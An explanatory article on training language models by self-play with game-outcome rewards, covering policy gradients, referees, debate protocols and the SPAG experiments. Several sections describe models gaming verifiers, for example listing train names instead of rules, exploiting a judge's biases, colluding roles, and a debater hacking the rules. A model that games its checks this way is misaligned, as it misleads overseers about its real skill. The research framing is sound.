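# Self-play with game-outcome rewards for training large language models

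## How a win becomes a training reward

In self-play with game-outcome rewards, a large language model plays a game against itself, or against a copy or earlier version of itself. Training then makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely. The game can be noughts and crosses, poker, a word game or a debate. Since 2024, several research groups have used the method in the hope that practice at games will improve an ability outside the game (the intended skill), most often mathematical or logical reasoning. The reward depends only on whether a player won, lost or drew, so it measures the intended skill at best indirectly.

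### The policy gradient

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and samples one. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. A language model is a policy in this sense. When it plays a game, the situation is a prompt with the rules and the current position, and the action is a complete reply, usually some written reasoning followed by a move. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this with classical reinforcement learning, where the learner starts from random behaviour and often receives a reward at every step. A language model already has many abilities from its earlier training, and it usually receives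 a single reward for the whole reply. In a game, the reward arrives only after the last move.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its probabilities, so that rewarded play becomes more likely. The difficulty is that nobody can differentiate the result of a poker hand with respect to those numbers. The policy gradient gets round this with a piece of calculus. Expected reward is a sum over all possible games, each game's probability times its reward, and only the probabilities depend on the parameters. Since the gradient of a probability *p* equals *p* times the gradient of log *p*, the gradient of the expected reward is itself an average over games, and a model can estimate an average by playing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, write the estimate for self-play as follows:

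$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(R(\tau_i)-b_i\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

The sum runs over $N$ records, where a record $\tau_i$ contains everything that one player saw and wrote in one game. The parameters are $\theta$ and the policy is $\pi_\theta$, so $\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the probability of the replies in that record under the current model. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes those replies more likely. The reward $R(\tau_i)$ is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The baseline $b_i$ estimates the reward that this player could have expected before the game began. The training program moves $\theta$ a small step in the direction of the result, $\hat{g}$.

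The baseline matters because most games favour one side. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns −1, and the first player wins 60 per cent of games and loses the rest. Its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Subtracting this baseline makes its wins count as 0.8 and its losses as −1.2. The second player's expected reward is −0.2, so its wins count as 1.2 and its losses as −0.8. As long as the baseline does not depend on the player's own moves, subtracting it removes much of the noise from the update without changing its average direction.

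In this simple form, every token in a winning record gets the same reward, even those in blunders. Only averaging over many games separates the moves that helped from the incidental ones. Li and colleagues also have to treat each seat in turn as the learner, with the opponent's moves held fixed, because in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the reward averaged over both seats is always zero, however well the model plays.

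### Verifiable rewards

The older way to obtain a reward is to ask people which of two outputs they prefer and train a second network, a reward model, to predict their choices. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for a simpler method, in which a deterministic function replaces the reward model and checks the output, for instance by testing whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches a known solution. In Lambert's description, the model answers many questions several times each, the program takes a gradient step towards the correct answers, and this short cycle repeats on the same questions, sometimes for hundreds of passes.

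This works only where someone has collected questions with answers, and only on questions of the right difficulty. If the model always succeeds or always fails, every attempt earns the same reward, so the update can't favour one attempt over another. Games relax both limits. Li and colleagues give three reasons for using them: the game engine computes the result, so nobody has to label anything; play produces as much data as the budget allows; and one model plays both sides, so the opponent improves along with the learner. An opponent of equal strength also tends to keep wins and losses mixed, and the formula above yields a useful signal only when they are.

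The idea is much older than language models. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned to evaluate backgammon positions by playing against itself, as he described in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*. After 1.5 million games, it played only slightly below the best humans. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any records of human games, and within three days it beat an earlier version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) name the AlphaGo programs as the inspiration for their work with language models. Their work uses a game to improve a model's reasoning, whereas TD-Gammon and AlphaGo Zero were trained only to win the games they played.

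### Families of games and kinds of referee

Every design needs a referee, meaning some way to decide who won. The designs fall into three families, depending on whether the referee is a set of fixed rules, a program that someone runs, or a judge.

Rule-scored games include board games, card games and some word games. Cheng and colleagues use a word game in which an attacker knows a secret word and tries to get a defender to say it, while the defender tries to guess the word. The referee only has to check whether the defender said the word in conversation or declared it as a guess.

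In a debate, the players argue before a judge, which is itself a language model or a person and can therefore be mistaken. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, have one model both solve mathematics problems and attack the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

Generator-verifier loops pair a role that produces something with a role or program that checks it. Often a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses a Python interpreter or the compiler of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, as the referee. The solver earns a reward for each correct attempt. The proposer's reward is commonly one minus the solver's success rate, provided the solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so a task solved in two of eight attempts earns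 the proposer 0.75. Other loops pair a prover, which writes solutions, with a learned verifier that accepts or rejects them, so the reward again depends on a judge that can make mistakes. Many loops are also mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

The referees differ in the mistakes they can make. Fixed rules, if coded correctly, always score a game of noughts and crosses correctly. A program that runs tests can pass wrong code because tests cover only some of the possible inputs, as Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Propose, Solve, Verify*. They instead use a formal verifier, which accepts a program only if it provably meets a written specification on every permitted input. But the specification itself can be incomplete. For example, one that requires only that the output be a sorted list accepts a program that always returns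 an empty list. A judge can be wrong about any case, and if its errors follow a pattern, a player can learn that pattern.

### What "verifiable" leaves open

A reward is verifiable if someone can check the win, but a checkable win may not measure the intended skill. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) shows this with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains, labels every train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a general rule, such as that a train with a red car goes east. The usual checker tests only whether the submitted rule gives the right labels for the trains in the puzzle. Instead of submitting a general rule, some models listed the eastbound trains by name, and the checker accepted their answers.

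Helff and colleagues then renamed the trains and cars and checked the same outputs again, since a genuine rule would still pass but a list of names would fail. Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, produced such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral produced none. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone is weak evidence about the cause. For stronger evidence, Helff and colleagues trained two identical base models with the same procedure and changed only the checker. Under the usual checker, the reward diverged from the score on the renamed puzzles midway through training, and the gap kept growing. Under the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. The evidence comes from a single type of puzzle, but the mechanism does not seem specific to train puzzles.

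*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a similar failure in a task where models explain the decisions of policies written as code. A checker that used only the final outcome ranked faithful explanations above unfaithful ones no better than chance, with an error rate of 0.504. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) shows that realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and tool calls also let search and simple reinforcement learning find outputs with high reward and low correctness.

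In all these cases, the checker at least examined the intended task. The score in a rule-scored game is less directly tied to that task. A referee can score ten thousand rounds of poker without error, but the results don't show whether the winner has become better at algebra.

### Four ways for training to fail

Collusion occurs when two roles both gain reward by behaviour that defeats the purpose of the game. For example, a proposer and a solver might each earn a point whenever the solver solves a long problem, because the designers assume that long problems are hard. The proposer could then write a three-page problem with the answer in the last line, and the solver could copy it, so that both earn a point. This cannot happen in a strictly zero-sum game, because the two roles cannot gain at once.

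Self-play stalls when the models keep playing, often with even results, but the intended skill stops improving. If two copies of a model learn to draw every game of noughts and crosses, the reward is always 0, the baseline settles at 0, and the update becomes zero. Other cases are harder to spot. Kenton and colleagues note that a steady win rate can also occur while both players are changing their strategies, so they match players from different stages of training against each other.

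Collapse is a lasting decline during training in the intended skill or in the model's reasoning text. For example, a model might reason in writing before each move in a bluffing game but win just as often when it doesn't. Over several hundred updates, its written reasoning shrinks to nothing. If it is then given an algebra problem, it writes a number without any working, and the number is usually wrong. Further play does not bring the working back. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the loss of reasoning text "thinking collapse".

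Judge exploitation means winning by taking advantage of a judge's errors rather than by doing better work. For example, a debater might learn that the judge favours any answer that ends by claiming two independent methods agree. It then adds this claim to every answer and wins more often, but makes as many mistakes as before. Much of the literature calls this "reward hacking", a broader term that also covers the train puzzles.

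### The gap between reward and skill

Suppose a judge passes 90 of 100 answers, but only 60 of the 100 are correct. The average reward is 0.90 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the reward overstates skill by 0.30. This gap is the share of answers wrongly passed minus the share wrongly rejected. If the judge passed every correct answer, it also passed 30 wrong ones, a third of everything it passed. If it rejected some correct answers, it passed more than 30 wrong ones, and possibly all 40.

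A gap of zero can also mislead. A judge that passed 60 of these answers at random would pass, on average, 36 correct ones and 24 wrong ones. Its gap would be zero even though its verdicts were worthless. Kenton and colleagues report a correlation coefficient alongside reward and accuracy. It uses all four combinations of verdict and truth, so it would reveal such a judge.

Suppose that earlier in the same run the judge passed 80 answers in 100, and 65 of those were correct. Reward has since risen from 0.80 to 0.90, while accuracy has fallen from 0.65 to 0.60. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), under a fixed referee that accepts every correct answer, accuracy falls as reward rises when the share of wrong answers among the passes grows enough to outweigh the gain from passing more answers.

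Moya and colleagues prove that nobody can detect this from the training record alone, because training depends only on the verdicts, whether or not the answers are correct. If all 90 passed answers had been correct, the same process would have generated the prompts, replies, verdicts and gradients, so a monitor that sees only these would raise its alarm equally often in either case. More detailed logs do not help. A penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point cannot guarantee a cure either, since it too uses only the model and the verdicts. An engineer who reads the transcripts will often notice a wrong answer, but only by using knowledge of what is correct, which the record does not contain.

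To measure the gap, researchers therefore need a hidden answer key, which they use only to measure accuracy and which neither the players nor the judge see. If the key affected the reward, the experiment would no longer show what happens in training without one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses an exact checker as the key. It scores every answer while a flawed checker supplies the reward, so researchers can see the gap at each step. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tracks the same kind of gap for a model rewarded for agreement among its own answers.

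### Kinds of evidence

The evidence for claims about self-play varies considerably in strength. A proof, such as the one by Moya and colleagues, establishes what must happen under stated assumptions, but a real training run may violate them. A transfer test measures improvement on tasks outside training, as when Liu and colleagues train on three games and test on mathematics. It can show that a model improved after playing, but not that playing caused the improvement, since any further training might have had the same effect.

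Controls address that doubt. Li and colleagues, for instance, compare data from their synthesised games with an equal amount of reasoning data that involves no games. An ablation removes or changes one part of a method and leaves the rest alone, to identify which part mattered in a given set-up and at a given model size. Pu and colleagues, for example, switch off the filter that decides which self-written tasks enter training.

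The most direct test for judge exploitation is an audit, which compares the judge's verdicts with a hidden answer key. Audits require tasks with known answers, but Kenton and colleagues observe that on such tasks one could train on the answers and dispense with the judge. Audits are hardest to carry out on the tasks where designers most need a judge.

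## What game theory promises about self-play

Unlike an audit, which checks a training run after the fact, game theory lets researchers reason in advance, from the rules of the game alone, about where self-play should end up.

### The minimax theorem

The argument starts from a theorem that John von Neumann published in 1928. It covers games with two players, a finite number of actions for each, and payoffs that sum to zero. Players may randomise, so a strategy is a list of probabilities, one per action. Let $u(x_1,x_2)$ be the first player's expected payoff when the two use strategies $x_1$ and $x_2$. The second player's is then $-u(x_1,x_2)$. In the form given by Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, the theorem is:

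$$\max_{x_1}\min_{x_2}u(x_1,x_2)=\min_{x_2}\max_{x_1}u(x_1,x_2)$$

On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. The two sides are equal, so committing second gives no advantage. The amount they both equal is called the value of the game. A pair of strategies that achieves it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can raise its expected payoff by changing its strategy alone.

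In a two-player zero-sum game, a player with an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game on average against any opponent, including opponents it never met in training, so it can make sense to train a model only against a copy of itself. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) states that self-play provably reaches optimal strategies in certain two-player zero-sum games, given enough model capacity and computation. This guarantee does not hold when the task involves collaborating with people.

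### Circling the equilibrium

Matching pennies is the standard small example. Anna and Ben each secretly choose heads or tails. Anna wins 1 from Ben if the coins match, and Ben wins 1 from Anna if they differ. If Anna plays heads with probability $p$ and Ben with probability $q$, Anna's expected payoff is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. If she plays heads 60 per cent of the time, Ben can always play tails, and she loses 0.2 per round on average. Ben can exploit any choice of $p$ except 0.5, where her expected payoff is 0 whatever he does. The same holds for Ben, so in equilibrium both play heads half the time, and the value of the game is 0.

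Now let both learn by gradient steps. The slope of Anna's payoff in $p$ is $2(2q-1)$, and the slope of Ben's payoff in $q$ is $-2(2p-1)$. At each update both move by 0.025 times their slope, starting from $p=0.70$ and $q=0.50$:

| Update | Anna's heads, $p$ | Ben's heads, $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 32 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 48 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 63 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Anna favours heads, so Ben shifts towards tails. Anna then shifts towards tails too, so Ben shifts towards heads. After 63 updates they are almost back where they began, but further from the equilibrium. Anna's win rate stays between 43 and 57 per cent throughout, so the contest looks even.

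Smaller steps reduce the outward drift but do not bring the players closer to the equilibrium. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the path closes into a circle. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) explains this by analogy with physics. The learning dynamics conserve an "energy" equal to the players' total distance from the equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove a similar result for a broad family of learning rules. If the equilibrium gives every action some probability, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

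The players' strategies, averaged over time, converge to the equilibrium. This result has limited practical use because designers normally keep the last network, and averaging the parameters of many networks does not average their strategies.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, worry about a more serious cycle of this kind. Two debaters could learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, which would let one of them go back to lying and win for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes helps. The first AlphaGo used such a pool, but its successors did not. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains why self-play should stabilize.

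### Why zero-sum players have nothing to agree on

Two players in a zero-sum game cannot both gain, so there is no deal that both would prefer. Taking turns winning does not change this, because the totals over many games also sum to zero. Liao and colleagues note that fully rational players of such a game therefore have no reason to talk to each other.

All this depends on the reward containing nothing except the result. Imagine that a designer adds 0.1 for every reply in the required format. A model can reason at length, which breaks the format, or coast on a short stock reply, which always earns the bonus. Reasoning helps a little, so that a reasoner beats a coaster in 52 games out of 100. The expected payoffs to players A and B are then:

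| Play | Game result only | With the 0.1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Both reason | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| A reasons, B coasts | 0.04 and −0.04 | 0.04 and 0.06 |
| A coasts, B reasons | −0.04 and 0.04 | 0.06 and 0.04 |
| Both coast | 0 and 0 | 0.10 and 0.10 |

The bonus changes each player's best choice from reasoning to coasting, whatever the other player does. Both players then coast, and each gets 0.10 more reward than before. The win rate is still 50 per cent, but the reasoning that the game was supposed to train has disappeared. A bonus for length would work the same way.

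If reasoning has a larger edge, so that a reasoner beats a coaster 60 times in 100, the reasoner earns 0.20 against a coaster, and a player choosing alone does better to reason. Both players would still be better off if they both coasted, but separate players would need some way to coordinate. Using the same weights for both players provides some of that coordination, because any update that makes coasting more likely does so on both sides. In this example, a training program that holds the opponent's moves fixed, as Li and colleagues do, still pushes towards reasoning, whereas one that credits each record with both players' combined reward pushes towards coasting.

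Sharing weights also has the advantage of keeping the two sides equally strong. Irving and colleagues recommend it for debate, where a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute.

Designers can also choose how closely the players' interests align. In their bargaining experiments, Liao and colleagues give each player a reward of $X+\lambda Y$, where $X$ is its own score and $Y$ is the other player's. At $\lambda=-1$ the game is zero-sum, at 0 each player's reward is its own score, and at 1 both players receive the same reward.

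If the judge always names exactly one winner, the payoffs sum to zero even when it is wrong, so one player can exploit its mistakes but the two cannot both gain by colluding. Collusion becomes possible when the judge scores the roles separately. Suppose a solver earns 1 if the judge accepts its answer, and a critic earns 1 if the judge accepts its report on that answer. When the answer is wrong and the critic reports the mistake, the solver earns 0 and the critic earns 1 if the judge agrees. If the critic instead reports no mistake and the judge misses the mistake, both earn 1. A critic whose difficult objections often fail to persuade the judge will do better by reporting no mistake.

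Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest, but rejected the idea because the two could settle on false statements that are consistent with each other. They also pointed out that a debater able to hack the software could change the rules so that both sides win forever.

### Limits of the theorem

The minimax theorem describes only perfect play of the game itself. Whether such play improves performance on other tasks has to be tested experimentally.

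The theorem also does not show that training will find the equilibrium, only that one exists. In matching pennies, gradient steps can miss the equilibrium with only two numbers to adjust, and a language model has billions.

The theorem applies to whatever payoffs the judge awards. If the judge prefers long answers, the game still has an equilibrium, in which the players give long answers. Better training then brings the players closer to exploiting the judge perfectly. Debate theorists therefore had to find rules under which equilibrium play produces true answers.

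### Debate with unlimited debaters

In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks a winner. For example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge sees only the one line of argument that two strong opponents chose to pursue, rather than every consideration about every destination.

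The mathematical support for debate comes from complexity theory. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They show that optimal debate before such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

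For example, Alice states how many primes there are below some 100-bit number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob points to that half. She splits that half again, and after about 100 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. But Bob has to know which half is wrong, and for that he may need to count the primes himself. The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

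In a small experiment published with the proposal, Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels, and it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. Two players then each named a digit, one of them truthfully, and took turns revealing pixels. The judge sided with the honest player 88.9 per cent of the time, or 74.4 per cent when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. The players chose their pixels by search, not training, and could not lie about a pixel's value, so the result is evidence about the rules of debate more than about how trained debaters behave.

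When people are the judges, the case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) shows this dependence in a simple model with two possible answers. The debaters, who know the truth, commit to an answer one after another and then present evidence for long enough to outweigh the judge's initial opinion. With two debaters, if the truth is even slightly easier to support, both tell the truth, because a lone liar would lose. If the falsehood is easier to support, both lie, even if they would mildly prefer the judge to be right.

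Adding a third debater changes the outcome because two who agree outweigh the third, whichever side they are on. It no longer matters how easy the truth is to support. If all three slightly prefer the judge to be wrong, all three lie. This shared preference is another example of payoffs that do not sum to a constant.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a problem that arises when debaters have limited computing power. They ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and fixed a series of loopholes in the rules, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but one remained that they could not close. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither knew where.

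Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime and splits this into two subclaims, that it has no factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false but can't say which. Anyone who could reliably pick the false subclaim in each round could factor the number.

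Barnes and Christiano think a judge might learn to distrust this trick. The physics arguments worried them more. A debater can build one by repeatedly adding subclaims that sound relevant and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano mapped two honest arguments, and each had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side on a single step. They concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions that the same computing power is enough to verify.

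### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by dropping the recursion. One model writes out its whole argument, the other names a step it considers wrong, and a person checks only that step. An honest critic only has to read the argument, which takes polynomial time, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

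Human judgement varies, so a second protocol uses probabilities. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, for example, a model might estimate a 3/4 probability that a rater would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If the opponent challenges this estimate, raters look at the study, and the model wins if about three quarters of them find one.

Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument, so the theorem also limits their effect on the final answer. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most a small amount, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most $K$ times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with $K^2$, so the method saves little unless $K$ is small relative to the length of the argument.

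The other assumptions are demanding too. A person must be able, in principle, to check the entire argument, and the models must predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the human judgements are wrong on some questions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds a practical difficulty. A computation that is short for an AI system can have a human-checkable version so long that the system could never write it out. The debaters would then have to explore it piece by piece, and the obfuscation problem would return. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) keeps the aim of checking that takes little effort, but develops protocols with a single prover and no opponent.

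### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to recursion and changes the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge. Alice earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and Bob loses the same amount.

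Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose Alice splits the false claim about RSA-2048 into claims about ten intervals, exactly one of which contains the smaller factor. Bob gives each claim a 10 per cent chance of being the false one. Alice can't tell which one is false either, so she will usually pick a claim where Bob's probability is off by only 0.1, and her reward is small.

Bob can also make it harder for an honest prover to win by assigning low probabilities to the parts of a correct argument. To show that an honest Alice wins, the theorem assumes that she can answer every subclaim correctly and that the argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$.

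If two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most do has $\rho=4$, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority. A proof with ten essential steps has $\rho=10$, because a 10 per cent chance of error in each step can be enough to guarantee that some step is wrong. An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities and contained an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

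With $d$ levels of recursion, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. For $\rho=4$ and three levels, this is 1/256, which is a weak training signal. Bob's guarantee against a dishonest Alice requires neither assumption, so a false argument gains nothing on average, although a true but unstable argument loses.

This is a leader-follower equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best reply. If both assumptions hold on nearly all questions, Alice answers nearly all of them correctly at any such equilibrium. The result holds on average over many questions, so the verdict in any one debate can still be wrong.

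The bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small. More seriously, the proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers, which nobody can run in practice. The proof shows that a Bob with modest computation exists, but training would still have to find him. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tried this with small language models, and training did not find such a Bob.

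### The original prover-verifier game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses one prover and also trains the judge, called the verifier. On a yes-or-no question, the verifier earns a reward for answering correctly, and the prover earns one whenever the verifier answers yes. Their rewards align when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no, so the game is mixed-motive. Computing the verifier's reward requires a correct label for every training question.

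Anil and colleagues want an equilibrium at which some prover can convince the verifier of every true claim and no prover can convince it of a false one. Whether the game has that property depends on who commits to a strategy first, and on when the players see the question. They compare eight orderings:

- If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can simply adopt the rule "always give this answer" and ignore the prover.
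- If the prover commits first, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information, because the verifier would use any information against it on the false claims.
- If both commit at once, before the question appears, the desired outcome is an equilibrium. So is one in which the verifier ignores the prover, and neither player can leave it alone.
- If the verifier commits first and the question comes afterwards, every equilibrium has the desired property, provided that a sound method of checking exists and the verifier is able to carry it out.

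Training with a true leader and follower takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in alternation. To test the verifier, they froze it and either kept training the prover against it or optimised the messages directly. In one task, the verifier saw only part of a 10-by-10 image and had to determine the colour of a small plus sign in it, with the prover suggesting where to look. Of the claims that the frozen verifier accepted, 99 to 100 per cent were true. The figure was 0 for a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover, although it too had accepted every true claim before the attack. Both tasks in the study are tiny, and, as Anil and colleagues acknowledge, their search may have missed false proofs that the verifier would accept.

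## Training on rule-scored games and testing on other tasks

Two studies tested whether skill at a game carries over to other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained models on a word game, using a method they named SPAG (self-play of adversarial language games). Liu and colleagues trained models on a board game, a card game and a trading game, using a method they named SPIRAL. Before and after training, both groups tested their models on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions) in subjects such as mathematics, science and logic.

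### Adversarial Taboo

The word game in SPAG is Adversarial Taboo, in which an attacker tries to get a defender to say a target word in conversation before the defender guesses it. The attacker may raise any related topic, but it loses if it says the word. The defender may announce one guess at the word, and it wins if the guess is right and loses if it is wrong. If nobody has won after five turns each, the game is a draw.

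In one game between two copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the target word was "momentum". The attacker asked what came to mind about physics, and the defender named gravity, force, energy and motion. The attacker then described a ball moving at constant speed and asked what property keeps it going in the same direction. The defender lost the game by answering that it was the ball's momentum.

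In another game the word was "panda". The attacker described a black-and-white creature native to China and asked for a guess. The defender twice said it wasn't sure and asked for another clue. After the third clue, which mentioned bamboo, it guessed the word and won. The attacker had played badly, because every clue made the word easier to guess and none prompted the defender to say it by accident.

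The referee is a short program that lists each target word's plural and its forms with endings such as "-ing" and "-ed", then searches both players' lines for anything on the list. The choice of which forms to include is somewhat arbitrary. In a game about "vaccine", the defender mentioned vaccination in its first reply without penalty and won with its second. In a game about "credit", the defender lost because it mentioned credit cards.

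The rules also let both players avoid losing. A defender that answers every question by asking for another hint never says the target word, and an attacker that talks about the weather reveals nothing about it. Two such players draw every game, and neither can gain by changing only its own behaviour, so they are at an equilibrium. Perfect play of Adversarial Taboo may therefore need no reasoning. Whether training leads to this kind of play depends on how it treats draws and losses.

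### Learning only from wins

The open models of the time could not reliably follow the rules from a description, so Cheng and colleagues began with distillation. GPT-4 played one game against itself for each of 30,000 common words, and the smaller models learned to reproduce the winners' replies.

Three rounds, or epochs, of self-play followed. In each, a frozen copy of the model played itself once for every word in a list of about 50,000, and the model then trained on the recorded games. Cheng and colleagues chose this offline learning, in which the model plays no new games until it has finished training on the old ones, because generating whole conversations is slow.

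The attacker and the defender each learned only from the games they won, and draws were not used. Cheng and colleagues had found that negative weights on losing replies made training unstable and damaged the models' general language ability. Training only on wins also gives the defender no reward for a safe draw, whereas punishing losses would push it towards saying nothing of substance, since that is the surest way not to lose.

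For each role, training maximises the following quantity over the games that the role won:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x_t)}\,r_t-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}\bigr)\right]$$

Here $y_t$ is the winner's reply at turn $t$, $x_t$ is the prompt with the conversation so far, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the frozen copy that played the games. The fraction corrects for the difference between that copy and the current model. For example, a reply that the old model wrote with probability 0.010 and the current model would write with probability 0.015 counts one and a half times. The second term penalizes the current model for drifting from the old one. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far its probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Cheng and colleagues also add ordinary instruction data, 52,000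 requests with answers from the Alpaca dataset, so that the model does not lose its other abilities while it practises Taboo.

The rewards $r_t$ for a win add up to 1, and each turn counts 0.8 times as much as the one after it, because later replies are closer to the slip or guess that decides the game. The winner's replies get 0.44 and 0.56 in a two-turn win, and 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24 and 0.30 in a five-turn win. The reward for each reply therefore depends on the length of the game as well as on who won. Replies in short wins get more weight, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this encourages short games.

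The conversations got shorter over the three epochs, with fewer turns and shorter replies. Cheng and colleagues describe this as players choosing to win with less communication. This could reflect greater skill, but the weighting would have pushed toward shorter conversations even if skill had not improved.

### SPAG's results

Cheng and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B, a larger open model, on eight benchmarks and summarised each model by the geometric mean of its scores:

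| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then instruction data without games | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Imitation, then one epoch of self-play | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Imitation, then two epochs | 52.19 | 56.52 |
| Imitation, then three epochs | 52.58 | 56.75 |

LLaMA-2-7B gained 3.41 points, of which 1.05 came from imitating GPT-4. The other 2.36 should not all be credited to the games, because the self-play epochs also included the Alpaca data. The model that received more instruction data after imitation but played no games scored 51.20, compared with 51.69 after one epoch of self-play, so the games account for about half a point at that stage. For Baichuan, the difference is 0.29. These differences are small for single scores without repeated runs.

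The later epochs added another 0.89 and 0.66 points. No comparison run trained on instruction data for as long after imitation. However, a third epoch of Alpaca data without imitation lowered both models' averages, so the extra instruction data is less likely to explain the later gains.

The improvement was also uneven across tests. On LogiQA 2, a test of logical reading, LLaMA-2-7B's score rose from 25.32 to 30.98. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, its score rose from 45.80 to 47.11, while Baichuan's fell from 59.00 to 57.75. About half of that drop had already happened during imitation training.

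Cheng and colleagues repeated the procedure with two games in which neither player tries to trick the other, to test whether the contest mattered. In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other asks yes-or-no questions about it. Guess My City is similar but allows open questions. LLaMA-2-7B scored 46.43 after imitating Twenty Questions and 47.79 after self-play on it, both below the untrained model's score. With Guess My City, it scored 49.46 after imitation and 48.78 after self-play.

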